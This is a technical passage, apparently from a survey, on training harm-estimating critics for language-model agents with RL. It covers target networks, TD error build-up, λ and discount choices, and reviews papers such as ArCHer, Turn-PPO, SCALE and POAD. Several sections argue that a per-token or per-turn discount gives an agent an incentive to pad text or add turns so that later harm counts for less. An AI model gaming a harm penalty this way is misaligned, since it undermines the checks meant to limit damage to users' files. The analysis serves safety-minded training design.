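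### PPO already freezes its targets for a short time

Standard PPO computes value targets once per batch with the current critic, then makes several updates towards them. The old critic therefore acts as a target network until the next batch. *Turn-PPO* (2025) applies this kind of value loss to whole turns, using a critic that starts from a pretrained language model with its own value head.

This freeze is too short to do much. With four updates per batch, as in the harsher test of the search agent that collapsed, the two-state estimate passes 1 after 86 updates instead of 67. PPO's main protection is its nearly on-policy data, together with a λ close to 1. A separate target network would add a longer delay, which PPO seldom needs.

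Critics trained on stored data lose the protection of on-policy sampling. They can also go through hundreds of updates on old episodes before the agent produces many new ones. If the target moved with every update, the feedback could build up over many updates.

### ArCHer: target copies with stored conversations

In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) trained language-model agents this way, with critics that predict reward. Most of their agents used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters and was already old at the time. The tasks included guessing a hidden word in twenty questions, guessing a city, playing a text-based detective game and buying items from a simulated web shop.

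ArCHer splits learning into two levels. At the upper level, critics evaluate whole utterances, which correspond to turns here. At the lower level, the policy learns to generate each utterance token by token, with the critics' estimate of the utterance's advantage as its reward.

The critics consist of a function Q(s, a), which values an utterance a after conversation history s, and a function V(s), which values the history alone. Both have delayed copies, marked here with a bar, and they train on the squared errors

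$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a')\big)^2$$

The history s, utterance a, reward r and next history s′ come from a buffer of earlier conversations, but the utterance a′ is sampled from the current policy. Q therefore learns from old conversations, while V's estimates reflect what the agent would write now. This corrects for lag, but it also produces the mismatch of states described in the previous section.

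In each round, the agent completed 128 new conversations (512 in the web shop). The critics then received 50 updates and the policy received 3. In the first 10 to 20 rounds, only the critics were trained, so the policy didn't learn from untrained critics.

In the twenty-questions game, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, on a scale from −20 to 0, while PPO needed more than 100,000. ArCHer also ended with better results than every other method tested on the four harder tasks, and it matched the best of them on the detective game.

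It's hard to say how much the target copies contributed, because Zhou and colleagues report no run without them. They list the averaging setting as 0.9 without saying whether this is the share of the old copy or of the new critic. Either way, the copy follows the critic quickly, taking in half of any change within seven updates and almost catching up during each round of 50.

Training became unstable when the buffer held only the 48 most recent conversations, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Larger buffers made it steadier, so old data can help stabilize a bootstrapped critic, even though it can also destabilize one. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the TD targets with observed returns. This version learned faster at first but didn't improve reliably. It also used a smaller buffer, so the change of target may not be the only reason.

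When the agent learned from a fixed set of past conversations, target networks didn't prevent a collapse. One version of the agent scored −20, the lowest possible result, because nothing kept the policy close to the utterances in the data. Adding a loss that trained the policy to imitate those utterances raised the score to −15.3.

ArCHer's results apply only partly to a cost critic. In the guessing games, the agent received a reward of −1 after almost every question, so the critics had a signal at each turn, and an episode lasted at most twenty questions. A cost critic has far less data for correcting its predictions when a deletion happens once in 500 episodes.

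### Target copies in newer agents

Newer agent methods that use a copy don't always use it as a bootstrapping target. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) train agents on household, shopping and science tasks with FACTOR. This method returns to two intermediate points of an episode, runs four short continuations from each, and trains a small value head on the observed returns. It then uses a frozen copy of the head to divide the episode's overall advantage among the actions, based on how the predicted value changes from one action to the next.

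The head's predictions therefore never enter its training targets, so the feedback loop of the two-state example can't form. The credits also add up to the episode's overall advantage however wrong the head is, so its errors can only move credit between actions. Because of the extra continuations, FACTOR used 3.5 times as many environment interactions as the method it builds on and took 1.25 times as long to train. For a cost critic, the same approach would need continuations that reach the harm. A short continuation from turn 3 of the cleanup example would end long before the deletion.

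### The price in memory and delay

A copy of a seven-billion-parameter critic takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training the critic commonly takes around eight times as much, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight, so the copy adds relatively little if the critic already fits in memory. Developers can save memory by copying only the value head, but the copy's estimates then stay fixed only if the backbone is frozen too. A smaller critic also saves memory. *VETTA* (2026) kept only the early layers of its critic's language model, which substantially cut the critic's computing time while retaining strong results on household and shopping tasks.

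Delay is the more serious price for estimates of harm. Take the earlier example of lag, in which wrong paths become ten times as common and the true cost at the start rises from 0.002 to 0.02. Even if the critic in training learned this immediately, the share of the change still missing from the copy after n updates would be (1 − β)ⁿ. For β = 0.005, half of the change has arrived after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.995} \approx 138$$

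updates, when the copy predicts 0.011. It takes about 460 updates for 90% to arrive.

How much harm the agent does in the meantime depends on how often the critic trains. ArCHer makes 50 critic updates per round, so 138 updates take less than three rounds. At two updates per batch of 512 episodes, the same 138 updates would take 69 batches, or about 35,000 episodes.

The delay also adds up along an episode. If targets are one-step, each turn is one step and each state has its own estimate, a newly learned harm at turn 18 has to pass through the copy 14 times to reach turn 4. With slow averaging, half of the increase in estimated harm reaches turn 4 after about 2,700 updates, even if the critic fits each target instantly. With copying every 625 updates, none of it arrives for more than 8,000 updates. A neural network may carry the increase back sooner by generalising between turns, and a λ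 above 0 passes it back more directly.

In designs that set the penalty weight from observed harm, the weight would rise promptly while the critic lagged behind, so training would penalise harm more heavily before the critic's estimates reflected which action had caused it. After the agent stopped writing wrong paths, the same lag would make the target network keep predicting harm that no longer happened.

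### Normalisation layers as a substitute

A normalisation layer limits the size of a network's internal signals without a second network or a delay. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) studied layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each input to a standard mean and spread.

To see why this helps, let a be the amount by which a small change in a weight moves the prediction for the next state, and b the amount by which it moves the present one. Errors in that weight tend to grow when

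$$\gamma ab - b^2 > 0$$

In the two-state example, a = 2 and b = 1, so the left side is 0.98. The form of normalisation that Gallici and colleagues analyse keeps a at or below 1 for the last layer's weights, so the left side is at most (γ/2)², or about 0.245, whichever policy produced the data. A ridge penalty slightly above that amount removes the remaining risk. They prove convergence for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, under conditions that include bounded weights and shrinking step sizes.

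In practice they needed only a small penalty. Layer normalisation provided most of the stability in Baird's example and was enough on its own in every other environment they tested. They recommend using the penalty sparingly because a large one pulls the estimates towards zero, which for a cost critic again means predicting no harm.

The PQN system learned to play Atari games without a target network or a large buffer of old data. It reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 games, and removing the normalisation clearly hurt its results on a ten-game subset. But PQN still holds its targets fixed briefly, because it computes them once per batch and can reuse them for several updates, as PPO does. It also learns from fresh data, which is easier than learning from old episodes. The experiments mostly measured game scores, and a high score doesn't establish that the value estimates were accurate.

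Most current language models normalise the inputs to their output layer, so a value head attached there may have some of this protection by default. The theorem doesn't directly apply to these models, because they have many layers and learn extra scale factors after normalising. There seems to be no published comparison of a cost critic on a language model with and without a target network. Such a comparison would need to include an abrupt change in the agent's behaviour, because a target network that seems to cause no problems while the policy is steady may still be hundreds of updates behind when a new harm appears.

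## How does error build up over thousands of tokens?

Error builds up because a newly observed harm is slow to change the estimate at the mistake that led to it, observed outcomes count for less the further away they are, and small prediction errors can add up between the mistake and the harm. Experiments on control tasks have found reward critics with small TD errors but estimates that are far off. Reward critics for language-model agents also get worse far from the end of an episode, but nobody seems to have measured how much of this comes from bootstrapping.

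### A cost travels back one step at a time

In the cleanup example, a lookup-table critic trained with one-step TD needs fifteen passes to carry the harm from the deletion at turn 18 back to the mistake at turn 3, even if it fits every target exactly. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, the estimate at turn 3 takes about 150 passes to rise halfway to its final value.

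In PPO, each pass needs a new batch, because the targets for a batch stay fixed however many updates the code makes on it. The new batch must also contain a deletion, because the cost can move further back only through transcripts that include one. If 1 in 500 episodes has a deletion, 64% of 512-episode batches contain at least one, so fifteen passes take about 23 batches, or 12,000 episodes. If steps are tokens, the cost must move back 4,500 steps, which would take one-step TD about 7,000 batches.

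In these figures, the wrong-path transcripts from different episodes count as the same state, which a neural network can only approximate. A critic that learns from stored episodes can replay a single deletion many times, so it doesn't have to wait for new deletions.

*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), a study of control tasks, points out that errors spread in the same way. If a tool returns an alarming but harmless message at turn 12 and the critic overestimates the danger there, the next passes raise the estimates for turn 11, then turn 10, and so on.

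### Observed harm loses weight with distance

GAE with λ above 0 passes part of the cost back directly. For a complete episode with γ = 1, the critic's target works out as

$$\hat A_t + V(s_t) = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^k c_{t+k} \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^k\, V(s_{t+k+1})$$

A cost k steps ahead has weight λ^k, and the critic's own predictions supply the rest. (With γ below 1, the weight is (γλ)^k.)

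| λ | Weight after 15 steps | After 300 steps (one turn of tokens) | After 4,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.0000002 | about 10^−100 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.05 | about 10^−20 |
| 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

With λ = 0.95 per token, the target right after the wrong path is in effect a weighted average of the critic's predictions for later tokens, with 95% of the weight on the next 58. Most or all of those 58 tokens belong to the same turn, so the early estimate depends on whether the critic has already learned to predict harm there. The average is centered about 20 tokens ahead, so the prediction of harm spreads back about 20 tokens with each batch that contains a deletion. A lookup-table critic would need about 225 such batches to cover the 4,500 tokens. λ would have to be about 0.99983 per token to give the deletion the same weight, 0.46, that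 it has when each step is a turn.

A λ of 0.95 is a common default in language-model training, carried over from control tasks. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) identifies this setting as one of two reasons why PPO failed on maths problems that need long written reasoning. The critic in that study predicted reward, and each episode was a single response with the reward at the last token. With λ below 1, almost none of that reward reached the early tokens.

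Training can be unstable even when λ is much closer to 1. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward. With a variant of PPO, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at λ = 0.99. This evidence also concerns reward critics on single responses. It links the instability to the use of critic predictions, but changing λ affected both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

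### Small errors can add up

A critic can have a tiny TD error at every step and still be far off at the start. Define the residual at a step as

$$e_t = V(s_t) - c_t - V(s_{t+1})$$

which is the TD error with its sign reversed when γ = 1. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, show that along a fixed sequence of steps with a known final value, the error in an estimate is exactly the sum of the residuals after it:

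$$V(s_t) - V_c(s_t) = \sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1} e_\tau$$

Suppose the critic's prediction is correct at the moment of the deletion, but at each of the 4,500 tokens before it, the prediction is 0.0001 lower than at the next token. These gaps add up to 0.45, so the critic predicts 0.55 right after the mistake instead of 1. The squared TD error is only 0.00000001 per token, so the training loss would look very low.

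If the policy update uses one-step TD errors as advantages, it also assigns the missing 0.45 to the wrong tokens. The tokens that spell out the wrong path get a cost advantage of about 0.55 instead of 0.998. The 4,500 tokens that follow share the remaining 0.45, although none of them made the deletion more likely.

This calculation assumes that the errors never cancel. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, their typical sum would grow with the square root of the number of steps, giving about 0.007 instead of 0.45. Xu and colleagues also note that a lookup table trained to convergence has no residuals. Residuals persist when the critic can't represent the true values, when training stops early, or when a target network lags.

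A cost critic's errors could plausibly all have the same sign, because anything that pulls its estimates towards zero moves them all in the same direction. Xu and colleagues use this shrinkage as their example of errors that add up in proportion to the number of steps. If each prediction is 0.1% lower than the next one, the estimate 4,500 tokens before a deletion that is certain to happen is 0.011 rather than 1. A discount factor γ below 1 limits the build-up to roughly the last 1/(1 − γ) steps, but it also reduces the weight given to distant harm.

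Yuan and colleagues found same-sign errors in a reward critic at the start of training. They had initialized the critic from a reward model, as is common. Reward models learn to score finished responses and tend to give unfinished ones lower scores, so the critic's predictions rose as a response got longer. This made the TD errors mostly positive, and early tokens appeared better than they were. The language model began to write shorter responses, and its maths results got worse. A cost critic initialized from a model that scores finished transcripts could have a similar fault, with each token appearing to add a little risk.

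Treating each turn, rather than each token, as one step reduces the number of errors but doesn't necessarily reduce their sum. Fifteen errors of 0.0001 would total only 0.0015, but each turn covers 300 tokens and an unpredictable tool reply, so its error may be much larger. If the error is 0.03 per turn, the total is again 0.45.

The predictions of a reward critic in a language-model agent show why errors per token and per turn could differ in size. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), differences between turns accounted for about 90% of the variance in the critic's predictions within an episode. But the jumps at turn boundaries made up only 9.2% of the total squared change in predictions from one token to the next, because the many small changes within turns added up. Both figures measure the critic's predictions rather than its errors, so they don't settle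 whether a critic that works turn by turn accumulates less error.

### A lock with thousands of steps

The most direct evidence of accumulation comes from reward critics in a toy control task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a "combination lock", a line of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, so the true values are known exactly. They trained one critic on targets computed one step ahead and another on targets computed 64 steps ahead, with no discounting (γ = 1) and stored data that covered every state.

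The two critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. The task stayed the same while the number of bootstrapped steps changed, so the difference is good evidence against one-step bootstrapping over long distances.

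In Xu and colleagues' runs on a modified version of the lock, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock's length rose from 512 to 4,096 states. The sum of residuals would grow eightfold if each residual stayed the same size, or 64-fold if the residuals also grew in proportion to the true values. The slow movement of values backward through the lock probably explains much of the rest. If these runs used the target-network rate of 0.005 listed for the main experiments, the target network delayed each step by 200 updates on average, so a value would need about 820,000 of the million training updates to cross the longest lock.

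The lock differs greatly from the cleanup example because its steps are deterministic, its states are simple, and it gives a reward at every step. A cost critic for text would have to learn from rare harms that follow unpredictable tool replies, so the size of the effect for such a critic is unknown.

### Reward critics rank actions worse far from the end

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward critics trained with ordinary PPO perform at different distances from the end of an episode. Its language-model agents worked in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

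They sampled several alternative actions from one transcript prefix (everything up to a chosen step) and ran each action to the end of the episode several times. The average return of those runs was used as a reference value for the action. Further runs from the prefix itself gave a reference value for the state. They then divided each benchmark's prefixes into three equal groups (near, mid and far) by the number of steps remaining.

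They used two measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

A perfect critic scores 1, one that always makes the same prediction scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Action-ordering accuracy is the share of pairs of actions from the same prefix that the critic ranks in the same order as the reference values. The critic ranks actions by the immediate reward plus its discounted prediction for the next state. Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right.

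Explained variance and ordering accuracy detect different faults. A cleanup critic that predicts 0.55 after a wrong path and 0 after a correct one explains about 80% of the variance in observed cost and always ranks the two paths correctly. Accumulated error lowers ordering accuracy only if it affects the alternatives differently. Explained variance is meaningful only if G is an observed outcome. When Qi and colleagues computed it against bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1 because the critic was largely predicting its own earlier output, while training remained unstable.

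Liu and colleagues found that explained variance fell from the near group to the far group on both benchmarks. Ordering accuracy also fell, and was close to random guessing in the far group. During training, ordering accuracy improved overall but unevenly. The value loss, which measures how far predictions are from their training targets, first fell, then rebounded and fluctuated. The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't give the numerical values in the text or appendix.

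Sparse feedback or too little data could produce the same pattern without any bootstrapping. Rewards mostly arrive at the end of these tasks, and more can happen between an early prefix and the outcome, so even a critic trained only on observed returns would be less accurate on early prefixes. Liu and colleagues don't compare critics with different λ at the same distance, or report γ or λ for this test. The episodes are also short. SCALE, the method they went on to develop, finished WebShop tasks in 6.9 steps on average. With λ = 0.95 per step, a reward seven steps away still has a weight of 0.70, so fading weights can't explain much of the decline on WebShop unless the PPO critic treated each token as a step.

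Noise in the reference values could account for part of the fall in ordering accuracy. Suppose two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, and each gets eight runs. The reference values would rank them correctly about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect critic would score about 58%. Actions far from the end may differ less in value because later choices can make up for earlier ones. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows that in tasks where one wrong choice rules out success, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of choices left. With fifteen choices left and an 80% chance of getting each one right, only about 1 run in 28 succeeds. Liu and colleagues don't state how many actions or runs they sampled.

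A critic's progress doesn't have to be uneven. *FOCUS* (2026) describes another reward critic for language-model agents. Training corrects this critic using sampled continuations, and its ranking of states agreed steadily better with sampled outcomes as training went on.

### Predicting success separately

SCALE adds a second output to the critic, a success head that predicts the probability of completing the task from the current prefix. The head learns from the observed outcome of each episode, so it doesn't bootstrap. An action gets credit if it raises this probability. Writing p_t for the prediction at step t and fixing the last one to the actual outcome S (1 for success and 0 for failure), the success advantage is

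$$\hat A^S_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda_S^k\,(p_{t+k+1} - p_t{}_{+k})$$

with its own parameter λ_S and no discount. Training adds this to the ordinary advantage as Â + βcÂ^S, where β is a fixed strength and c is a reliability weight between 0 and 1. With S̄ for the share of successes in the batch, the weight is

$$c = \Big[1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar S(1-\bar S)}\Big] \times \text{EV}$$

where BS is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and EV is the explained variance of the success predictions. The method limits both factors to between 0 and 1. They are equal when the predictions are right on average, so an explained variance of 0.5 then gives a weight of only 0.25.

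A version for harm could predict the probability of harm in the same way, but the reliability weight would need changing. In the cleanup example, 37% of batches of 500 episodes contain no deletion. The outcomes in such a batch don't vary, so the weight would normally fall to zero however good the predictions were. Averaging the reliability over many batches might avoid this.

SCALE's gains over the strongest competing methods were modest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 2.0 percentage points higher on ALFWorld and 1.5 points higher on both WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.9 points on ALFWorld, 4.1 on WebShop and 2.2 on ScienceWorld. These are averages over three runs, and the paper doesn't report their spread. On two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, SCALE had the best average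 score with both models tested, though another method scored slightly higher on AppWorld with the larger model.

SCALE's critic also had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks, and its value loss was generally lower and smoother. But a better critic doesn't guarantee a better agent. In *T1* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter agent, raising the critic's learning rate turned its explained variance positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat.

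Liu and colleagues removed parts of SCALE to find out which ones mattered. The scores below are averages over four attempts per task with an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Success head trained, but not used for credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| No success head | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Success credit from the next step only | 39.75 | 31.14 |
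| No return head | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

The version without a success head still beat PPO by 7 points on BFCL-v4 and 13 on AppWorld, so the success head can't account for the whole gain. Some of it may come from giving every token in an action the same advantage, but Liu and colleagues don't test this separately.

Using success credit from only the next step was worse than using none. That version sets λ_S to 0, so each action's credit is the difference between two neighbouring predictions, and the observed outcome affects only the last action's credit. The success head learned from observed outcomes in either case, so the drop can't come from bootstrapped errors in its training. This result suggests that even a critic trained without bootstrapping can worsen the policy if each update relies on small local changes in the critic's predictions.

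## Should future harm be discounted per token, per turn or not at all?

A per-token discount works badly in long text episodes, because even a factor very close to 1 can shrink a harm thousands of tokens ahead to almost nothing. A mild per-turn discount shrinks future harm only a little. Not discounting harm is the simplest choice, because the critic then estimates the same quantity that a budget on total harm limits, and finite episodes limit the damage to bootstrapping. The experiments on this question all concern reward critics in language-model agents, so any conclusion about critics that estimate harm is an inference. Estimating value once per turn often worked better in those experiments than ordinary token-level training, and also assigning some credit within each turn usually worked better still.

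### What the discount leaves of the deletion

Harm k steps ahead enters the estimate of future harm with weight γ^k. In the cleanup example, the deletion comes 15 turns and 4,500 generated tokens after the wrong path.

| Discount factor | Applied per | Share of the deletion that remains | Delay that halves a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | turn | 86% | 69 turns |
| 0.9999 | token | 64% | 6,900 tokens, or 23 turns |
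| 0.999 | token | 1.1% | 690 tokens, or just over 2 turns |
| 0.99 | token | practically nothing (about 10^−20) | 69 tokens |

To match 0.99 per turn in this example, a per-token factor would have to be about 0.999966.

Both γ and λ give distant harm less weight, but only γ changes the correct estimate. With a low λ, further training can still bring the estimates to the true expected cost. With γ = 0.999 per token, even a perfect critic predicts only 0.011 right after the agent writes the wrong path, and further training won't raise the estimate. This discounting reduces the cost advantage of writing the wrong path from 0.998 to 0.011.

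A small gain in reward can outweigh such a small penalty. Suppose that handling paths carelessly saves effort and raises the expected task reward by 0.02, and that the weight μ on harm is 1. The discounted penalty is smaller than this gain, so training reinforces the careless habit, whereas the undiscounted penalty of 0.998 would easily outweigh the gain. Raising μ above 1.8 would reverse this, but it would also increase the penalty for immediate harms, which already count 90 times as much as the same harm 4,500 tokens later. The agent could then become extremely cautious about its next command but be careless about a script it will run in an hour.

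### What an undiscounted critic gives up

Discounting helps bootstrapping because each TD target carries over only γ times the error in the next prediction. An update that shrinks errors this way is called a contraction. At γ = 1, the errors no longer shrink, and adding the same constant to every prediction does not change the TD errors until the episode reaches a terminal state.

A finite episode does reach such an end, in a state whose value is 0. Write e_t for the error at step t. One pass through a lookup table, using the previous pass's predictions, gives

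$$e_t \leftarrow \gamma\, e_{t+1}, \qquad e_T = 0$$

After k passes, the estimates for the last k steps are exact, even with no discount (γ = 1). The estimates for all T steps of the episode are exact after T passes, which can be many. The known value at the end removes the errors that a discount would otherwise shrink.

A discount also can't reduce an inherited error without reducing the estimated harm by the same proportion, because both are multiplied by the same factor. Over 15 turns, a discount of 0.99 per turn removes 14% of each. Errors that build up along the way shrink less than the harm does, so they become larger relative to it. In the previous section's example, every token between the mistake and the deletion adds an error of 0.0001. Without a discount, the errors total 0.45 on a true value of 1. With γ = 0.9999 per token, they total 0.36, but the true value falls to 0.64, so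 the relative error rises from 45% to 57%.

Finite episodes don't fully protect a neural critic. An update for one transcript changes its predictions for others, so the argument about passes no longer holds exactly. Errors can also persist if the code bootstraps at a turn limit, because that isn't a true ending. The worst-case bound from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gets looser as γ rises. At λ = 0.95, its factor is about 6 for γ = 0.99 and about 500 for γ = 0.9999, and at γ = 1 there is no bound. But if λ is 1 and episodes are complete, the critic learns from observed harm and doesn't need a contraction.

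### Longer responses make harm look smaller

Under a per-token discount, the same loss of files counts for less when the agent writes longer turns. If the agent writes 600 tokens per turn instead of 300, the deletion comes 9,000 tokens after the mistake instead of 4,500. The share of the harm that remains after discounting then falls from 1.1% to 0.012% at γ = 0.999, and from 64% to 41% at γ = 0.9999. This follows from the arithmetic, but there seems to be no experiment that tests it on a cost critic.

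A per-token discount makes harm count for less when more tokens come before it, so training that minimises discounted harm favours longer text before a harmful step. The incentive per token is tiny. At γ = 0.9999, one more token before a certain deletion lowers the discounted harm by 0.01%. However, an agent can write padding more easily than it can learn to check a path before deleting it. A per-token discount on the task reward discourages padding, because it makes late success worth less. If the designer discounts only harm, the objective doesn't discourage padding unless it includes a separate penalty on length.

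A per-turn discount doesn't depend on how many words the agent writes in each turn, but it still gives the agent an incentive to add turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra turn before the deletion reduces the discounted harm by 1%, so an agent could gain slightly by listing a folder a few more times before it runs the script.

A discount factor γ of 0.99 per turn can represent a 1% chance that a user stops the agent at each turn, which makes distant harm less certain. But if users interrupt episodes during training, the observed harm already reflects those interruptions, and a discount would count them twice. If interruptions happen only after deployment, simulating them would be clearer than including them in γ.

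### A discounted estimate doesn't measure an undiscounted budget

A discount also causes trouble when the designer compares the critic's estimate with a limit on harm. This too is reasoning from the definitions. Suppose the limit is 1 deletion in 1,000 episodes and the agent causes 1 in 500, twice the limit. The deletion at turn 18 lies about 5,100 tokens from the start of the episode. With γ = 0.999 per token, a perfect critic's estimate at the start is 0.002 × 0.006, or 0.000012, which is about one-eightieth of the limit. If the code sets the multiplier from this estimate, it falls to zero and training stops penalising deletions. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the estimate is 0.0017, which correctly exceeds the limit of 0.001.

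The designer can't fix this by shrinking the budget, because the right amount to shrink it by depends on when the harm happens. A deletion 300 tokens into the episode keeps 74% of its weight, while one at turn 18 keeps 0.6%. An agent could meet a smaller budget by causing the same number of deletions later.

Setting the multiplier from observed, undiscounted harm avoids the false reading. But if the critic still discounts, the multiplier responds to all harms equally while the policy update barely penalises actions whose harm comes much later. As long as late deletions keep total harm over budget, the multiplier keeps rising, and the added penalty falls mostly on actions shortly before a harm. Those may be the wrong actions to change, since by turn 18 the agent is running a script it treats as correct.

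### Two clocks: discount between turns only

A critic can predict a value at every token and still discount only once per turn. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, developed such a scheme for reward critics. They split the discount into γ_w, which applies between tokens of the same response, and γ_a, which applies between one response and the next. For a response of L tokens, the value after the first j tokens is then

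$$V(\text{after } j \text{ tokens}) = \gamma_w^{\,L-j}\,\big[\,R + \gamma_a V(\text{next turn})\,\big]$$

where R is the reward for the complete response. The bracket is the value that a method working with whole responses would use. If γ_w is 1, the two values agree. If γ_w is below 1, the token-level value is too small, and the gap widens with the length of the response. With γ_w = 0.99 and 300 tokens, the value after the first token is only 5% of the bracket. Wen and colleagues note that this builds in an assumption that later words in a sentence matter more than earlier ones, which is unrealistic for language.

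Their scheme sets γ_w to 1 and computes the critic's targets as follows:

1. For every token except the last in a response, the target is the critic's prediction one token later, without a discount.
2. For the last token, the target is the reward for the whole response plus γ_a times the prediction at the start of the next turn.

If this scheme were applied to future harm, there would be 15 turn boundaries between the prediction made after the wrong path and the deletion. The deletion would therefore have weight γ_a^15, however much the agent wrote in between. The scheme removes the effect of response length but not of extra turns.

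Wen and colleagues put these targets into PPO to make POAD. Its critic bootstraps, because its one-step targets use estimates from a target network. The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on cooking and household tasks, where an action has 5 to 10 tokens, and on a data science task, where the agent writes up to 128 tokens of code. They compared POAD with NTPO, which applies the same discount after every token, and TWOSOME, which values and updates each action as a whole.

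On the cooking and household tasks, POAD performed at least as well as TWOSOME by the end of training, learned faster and varied less across three training runs. NTPO did worse than POAD, and the gap was consistently larger on the coding task. Wen and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the coding task's longer actions, which fits the formula. At γ_w = 0.95, the value after the first token keeps 63% of its size in a 10-token action but only 0.15% in a 128-token one. The coding task also differs in other ways, so the comparison across tasks is only suggestive.

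The better test varied γ_w within one household task while holding γ_a at 0.95. The gap between NTPO and POAD grew as γ_w fell from 0.95 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. These values discount far more steeply than 0.999 or 0.9999, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a milder token discount would reduce performance over thousands of tokens.

Both POAD and TWOSOME also did much worse with no discount between turns (γ_a = 1) than with γ_a = 0.95. This is the strongest evidence here against using no discount at all, but it may not carry over to cost. Discounting reward encourages an agent to finish sooner. Without a discount, an agent gains nothing by being quick in the household tasks, where reward comes only on completion. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this incentive from any benefit of a steadier critic. Discounting cost would instead have the unwanted effect of favouring later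 harm.

If the reward and the cost have separate critics, they can also have separate discounts. At γ_a = 0.95, only 46% of the deletion's weight remains after 15 turns, so a designer might reasonably keep 0.95 for the reward and use 0.99 or 1 for the cost.

### One estimate per turn

*Turn-PPO* uses a critic that makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the environment's latest output, before the agent replies. The whole reply counts as a single action, and each of its tokens gets the same advantage. The critic's target is the discounted return from that turn to the end of the episode. As defined, the critic therefore doesn't bootstrap from its own predictions, although the policy's advantages still use them.

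The paper defends this design on the grounds that token-level training mixes steps that add a single token with steps that add a whole block of outside text. It argues that a critic that has to fit both kinds regresses towards an average and predicts each less accurately, but it doesn't measure the critic's accuracy to test this.

Turn-PPO earned a higher average reward than token-level PPO in all five comparisons. The gains were small on WebShop, where it scored 0.75 against 0.73 with one model, 0.80 against 0.77 with another, and 0.55 against 0.54 when the second model wrote long reasoning. The gains were larger on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and some moves can't be undone. There, Turn-PPO scored 2.29 against 1.93 with a three-billion-parameter model and 3.74 against 2.90 with a seven-billion-parameter one. GRPO, which has no critic, crashed in three of the five settings.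 The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

Turn-PPO's gain may come from its change to the policy update rather than from its critic. The update excludes a whole response if the response's probability has shifted too far, and this happened much more often than token-level PPO excluded single tokens. The search agent that collapsed, discussed earlier, also became steadier when training used one probability ratio per turn, which did not change how the critic was trained.

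The paper claims that token-level PPO must keep both γ and λ at exactly 1, because otherwise early tokens become "effectively invisible" and training diverges. It reports no runs that show this, and it doesn't explain whether "diverges" means that the critic's estimates grew or that the policy failed to learn. The ablations cover only the turn level, where γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 proved relatively stable and gave the best results on WebShop.

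Two other methods count λ in turns. *VETTA* uses γ = λ = 0.95 per turn for its turn-level advantages. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a method called MPO, which uses no discount and λ = 0.8 per turn. If a designer used the same settings for cost, the deletion would have the following weights at turn 3:

| Method | γ per turn | λ per turn | Weight in the cost value, γ^15 | Weight of the deletion's TD error in the advantage, (γλ)^15 |
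|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-PPO | 0.99 | 0.9 | 86% | 18% |
| VETTA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 46% | 21% |
| MPO | 1 | 0.8 | 100% | 3.5% |

MPO keeps the full harm in the critic's target, but its policy update depends almost entirely on the critic's learned prediction of that harm. This may work for MPO because its critic trains on observed returns and its tasks were shorter, with about eight turns per episode in the batches analysed. Among the λ values tested, 0.8 did better than both 0.6 and 0.85, but each setting had only one training run. Before a cost critic has seen many deletions, a λ closer to 1 would be safer, because the observed deletion would then count directly in the update for turn 3.

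### Why predictions inside a response can mislead

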